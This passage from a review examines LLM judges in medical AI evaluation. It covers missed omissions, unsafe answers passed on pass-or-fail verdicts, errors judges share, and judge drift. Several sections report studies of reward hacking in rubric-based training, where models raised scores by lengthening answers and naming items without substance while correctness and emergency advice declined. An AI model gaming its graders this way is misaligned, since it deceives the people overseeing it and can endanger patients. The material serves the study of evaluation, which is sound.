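*Same Verdict, Different Reasons* tested how well three judges (Llama 3.3 70B, the medical model OpenBioLLM 70B and GPT-5 Mini) detected omissions in chatbots' answers to medical questions. Their AUC, the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen complete answer above a randomly chosen incomplete one, ranged from 0.49 to 0.66, where 0.5 is guessing. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would still have had to read at least 90% of all the answers.

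F1 made the results look much better. Adding examples and an instruction to look for gaps raised Llama's F1 on HealthBench questions from 0.42 to 0.75, while its AUC went from 0.65 to 0.64. The judge called more answers incomplete but was no better at distinguishing them from complete ones. About 77% of these answers were incomplete, so a judge that flagged every answer would have had an F1 of 0.87.

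The HealthBench labels are only partly clinical, because GPT-4.1 decided whether each answer met the physicians' criteria. The judges did worse, with AUCs of 0.49 to 0.56, on the study's other dataset, where clinicians marked the omissions themselves.

When a judge and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, their reasons fully matched only 24.6% of the time. In one case, the clinician objected that the answer did not warn against weights that could drop on the abdomen, while the judge listed missing warnings about conditions such as preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. This case counts as agreement, but a team that used the judge's explanation to revise the answer would add the preeclampsia warning and still omit the one about weights.

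Where the verdicts differed, 50% to 81% of the judges' false alarms were about gaps that clinicians considered non-essential. In 49% to 77% of the misses, the judge had failed to detect the gap at all. A more lenient threshold would reduce the false alarms but would not help a judge detect the gaps it had missed.

### Unsafe answers that pass

Abou Mrad and colleagues describe a 2026 evaluation in which Gershon and colleagues tested a pediatric decision-support system. The judge models agreed with physicians when both used a graded safety scale. When prompted for a pass or fail verdict instead, the judges passed 89% to 100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe.

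These results can both be true. Agreement on a scale depends largely on putting answers in the right order, while a pass-or-fail verdict also depends on where the judge sets the cutoff. A judge could rank the unsafe answers lowest and still pass them all. If so, the team could keep the scale and set the cutoff itself using expert labels. Good agreement in one format does not show that the judge is safe in another, so a team has to test the judge on the exact question it will answer in use.

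### Errors that judges share

In the pediatric evaluation, panels of several models agreed with physicians no better than the best single judge did. The judges also agreed with one another more than with the physicians.

In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern across 42 judges and eight languages. On subjective qualities, the judges agreed with one another as much as people did, but they agreed with people only 58% to 66% as much as people agreed with one another. Most of the gap closed on the one rubric with a verifiable answer. The human scores came from two community-built Indic benchmarks rather than from panels of clinicians, lawyers or scientists.

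The study represents each judge's scores as a vector, and the human scores as another. If the judges' vectors all point the same way and the human vector points elsewhere, averaging the judges' scores cannot bring them closer to the human scores. The combined scores did converge on the direction the judges shared. Training spread the judges' scores over a wider range but did not turn them toward the direction of the human scores.

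A larger panel helps little when the judges share much of their error. Suppose each judge's error has a variance of 1, with 0.6 from errors that all the judges share and 0.4 from errors of its own. Averaging three judges' scores leaves a variance of 0.6 + 0.4/3 ≈ 0.73, and averaging a hundred still leaves just over 0.6.

Agreement among judges is therefore weak evidence that they are right. A team that treated the judges' consensus as correct would have missed the demographic bias in the Rwandan study and the strict examiner's reading in the Thai one.

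A judge may miss a system's errors if it tends to make the same ones. Li, Akhtar and colleagues found that 27 of 49 healthcare studies used only GPT models as judges, and they warn that a GPT judge may overlook whatever GPT models tend to get wrong. Only two of the studies tested whether a judge favored outputs from its own model. Using a judge from another model family is a sensible precaution, but it does not help with errors that most models make.

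### Choosing a prompt by the judge's score

A team that tries twenty prompts and keeps the one the judge scores highest is tuning its system to the judge, even without retraining anything, and this can lead it to make the wrong decision.

Suppose prompt A omits a needed emergency instruction from 2% of notes and prompt B omits it from 10%, but B's notes score 2 points higher for style. If the instruction is worth 40 points, B's additional omissions should lower its average score by 8% × 40 = 3.2 points, so A should win by 1.2. A judge that detects only a quarter of the omissions deducts 0.8 points instead, so B wins by 1.2. The team then adopts B and reports a higher score, even though B omits the instruction five times as often.

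A prompt can also improve one quality while worsening another that the judge does not measure. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a study of a prompt meant to stop clinical models from giving confident answers on too little evidence. Unsafe overconfidence fell by 24.7 percentage points when scored by one judge, but by only 13.1 points when scored by a judge from another model family. Correct diagnoses also fell, by 2 to 58 points depending on the model, and a hospital that looked only at the first judge's safety score would have missed this decline.

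### Training a model on rubric scores

Reinforcement learning applies the same pressure far more often. The model writes several answers to a question, the judge scores them against a rubric, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Over thousands of questions, the model can learn to raise its score without improving its answers, which is known as reward hacking.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated two causes of reward hacking: a judge that credits criteria the answer does not meet, and a rubric that leaves out something important. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then checked the judge's verdicts.

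With the weak judge, the training score rose sharply while the panel's score leveled off. Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria the judge had newly marked as met. The share that all three panel models rejected grew from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, this share stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise.

Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes. They accepted part of what a criterion required, credited statements that the answer only implied, or accepted a related topic in place of the specific point. For example, a criterion might require an answer to recommend both stopping a drug and repeating a blood test. If the judge accepts either one, training doesn't reward the model any more for including both. Splitting the criterion in two would fix this particular problem.

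A better judge did not make up for an incomplete rubric. For the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B, the panel of three models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without the rubric. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

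The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, while less than 9% depended on being correct or leaving something out. A long answer full of relevant-sounding statements could therefore score very well. The panel was made up of models, not physicians, and may have been biased toward short answers. That could explain some of the preference, but the lower rating for factual correctness is harder to explain this way.

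*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found an even larger reversal and traced much of it to how rubrics add up points. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics, with Doubao-mini as the judge. DeepSeek-V4-Pro then graded the results for coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's detailed rubrics for each case. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly.

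| Qwen3-4B | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Trained on summed points | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Trained on grouped criteria | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Training on summed points raised coverage by 5.5 points but cut appropriateness by more than half. The trained model's answers were four times as long. In one emergency, the advice to call 911 appeared only after 2,165 characters. When a user wrote only that their baby had a fever, the model replied with nearly 11,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria for the case.

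Shortening the answers by 42% left appropriateness about the same, so length alone does not explain the drop. A more convincing explanation comes from a test in which the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how the reward changed. Naming a specific item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. A model could therefore make both changes and still earn a much higher reward.

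The proposed solution, ProRubric, groups related criteria and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it. Suppose a rubric has five criteria worth one point each, and an answer fails only the one about calling an ambulance. With summed points, it scores 80%. If that criterion belongs to a group of three, the answer loses all three points and scores 40%. Each group also has a failure clause that cancels its credit for an error such as delaying urgent care.

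Grouping the original criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. The full method did better on both measures than training on summed points, but appropriateness was still 17 points below the untrained model's. The measured loss also depends on the grader, and was smaller with a judge from the same family as the training judge. DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded the answers using physicians' criteria, but no physician graded them.

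### Signs of trouble, and results in favor

A team can look for reward hacking during training by having a second judge grade the same answers. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) does this every 20 steps with a stronger judge from another model family, and tracks the share of criteria that the training judge credits but the stronger one rejects. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a public environment for testing detection methods.

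Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that needs no second judge. They had the trained model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then compared how likely it was to write those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrank while the model was really learning. With the weak judge, it stopped shrinking around when the panel's score peaked, while the training judge's score kept rising. Both kinds of check rely on the rubric, so neither can reveal what the rubric leaves out.

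Training on judge scores does not always make a model worse. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two judges given no rubric preferred the trained models for dialogue and creative writing. Several clinical models trained on judge scores, including those in *ClinAlign* and *Health-SCORE*, have also improved on benchmarks. Abou Mrad and colleagues note that two of the reports on such models include ratings by clinicians who did not know which system had written each answer.

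Blinded ratings are much better evidence here than benchmark scores. *ClinAlign* reported gains on HealthBench, but the fall in appropriateness also came with a higher score on HealthBench's detailed rubrics. None of these clinical studies used clinical measures independent of the judge to compare judge-made with clinician-made training labels, and the two reward-hacking studies did not measure harm to patients. The evidence so far shows that training on judge scores can go badly wrong, but not how often this happens in medicine.

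### When the judge itself changes

A score can also move because someone has changed the judge. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) measured this in the audit of three commercial AI scribes described in the previous section. Claude Opus 5 proposed possible errors in the scribes' notes, and judges decided which to confirm. The researchers had judges review 1,295 of these possible errors, from 115 notes, under different instructions.

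Under the strict instruction, the judge had to reject a candidate if there was any defensible reason to, while under the lenient one it had to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record.

| Judge and instruction | Candidates confirmed | Notes with a confirmed error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
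| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

Changing only the instruction multiplied the share of confirmed errors by more than eight, and changing only the model nearly doubled it. A hospital that made either change between two monthly reports could conclude that its scribe had become much worse, even if the notes were the same.

Neither instruction gives the true error rate. A physician on the research team checked 21 errors that the full strict review had confirmed and agreed with 20. The physician also checked nine candidate errors that the review had rejected, all rated important by the judges, and considered all nine genuine failures. The strict standard was therefore reliable for the errors it confirmed but excluded others that a clinician would count.

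A judge can change even after a team has settled on a prompt and rubric. Abou Mrad and colleagues point out that a vendor's update to the model creates a new judge even if the product's name stays the same. Teams seem to neglect this, since none of the 49 studies that Li, Akhtar and colleagues reviewed tested whether a judge's verdicts were stable over time.

A team can check whether the judge has changed by regularly having it score the same stored, expert-labeled outputs. If the scores shift by more than the usual variation between runs, the judge has changed. But a judge can remain consistent on old cases and do badly on new ones, so clinicians also need to label new ones.

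A cumulative-sum chart can show when disagreement on those fresh cases rises. Suppose clinicians normally disagree with the judge on 10% of cases, and 20% would be unacceptable. The team adds 0.85 to a running total for each disagreement and subtracts 0.15 for each agreement, never letting the total fall below zero. At a 10% rate, the total tends to stay low. At 20%, it rises by about 5 per 100 cases and eventually crosses a preset limit, triggering an alarm. The team then has to investigate whether the judge, the clinical system or the mix of patients has changed, because the alarm doesn't show which.

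### Sealed tests by experts

Abou Mrad and colleagues propose, as their main safeguard, making the final test independent of the judge. If a team used a judge to choose or train a new version of a system, clinicians should compare that version with the one it would replace, on cases not used in development. These clinicians should not have helped build the judge or choose the new version, and should not know which version wrote each output or how the judge scored it.

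Hiding the judge's scores matters because people defer to them. In a mammography study that the paper cites, incorrect AI suggestions roughly halved the accuracy of experienced radiologists. The team should also decide in advance what result would justify the change. It should report harms and results for different patient groups separately, because a better average could hide a new danger.

The evidence a change needs depends on how much harm it could do and how easily the hospital could reverse it. For a small, low-risk change, a blinded comparison on stored cases may be enough, followed by a monitored rollout. A broad, high-risk change needs a prospective test in the clinic. Abou Mrad and colleagues also want hospitals to agree in advance on when to return to the old version, even if the judge's scores are still improving. The benefits and drawbacks of these proposals are still untested.

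The paper gives no prices, but figures from earlier sections allow a rough estimate. If two physicians each read the old and new versions' notes for 200 cases, the 800 readings would take 133 hours at ten minutes each and cost about $26,700 at $200 an hour. If the physicians' safety verdicts differ between the two versions on 10% of cases, the test would measure the difference in the unsafe rate to within about 4.4 percentage points. Narrowing that to one point would take about 3,800 cases.

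Once the team uses results from a sealed set to revise the system, those cases become development data, and rotating them does not restore their independence. A hospital that released a new version every month and ran the 200-case test on fresh cases each time would need about 1,600 physician hours a year. It could reduce that by releasing fewer versions or by running the full test only for changes that could do serious harm.
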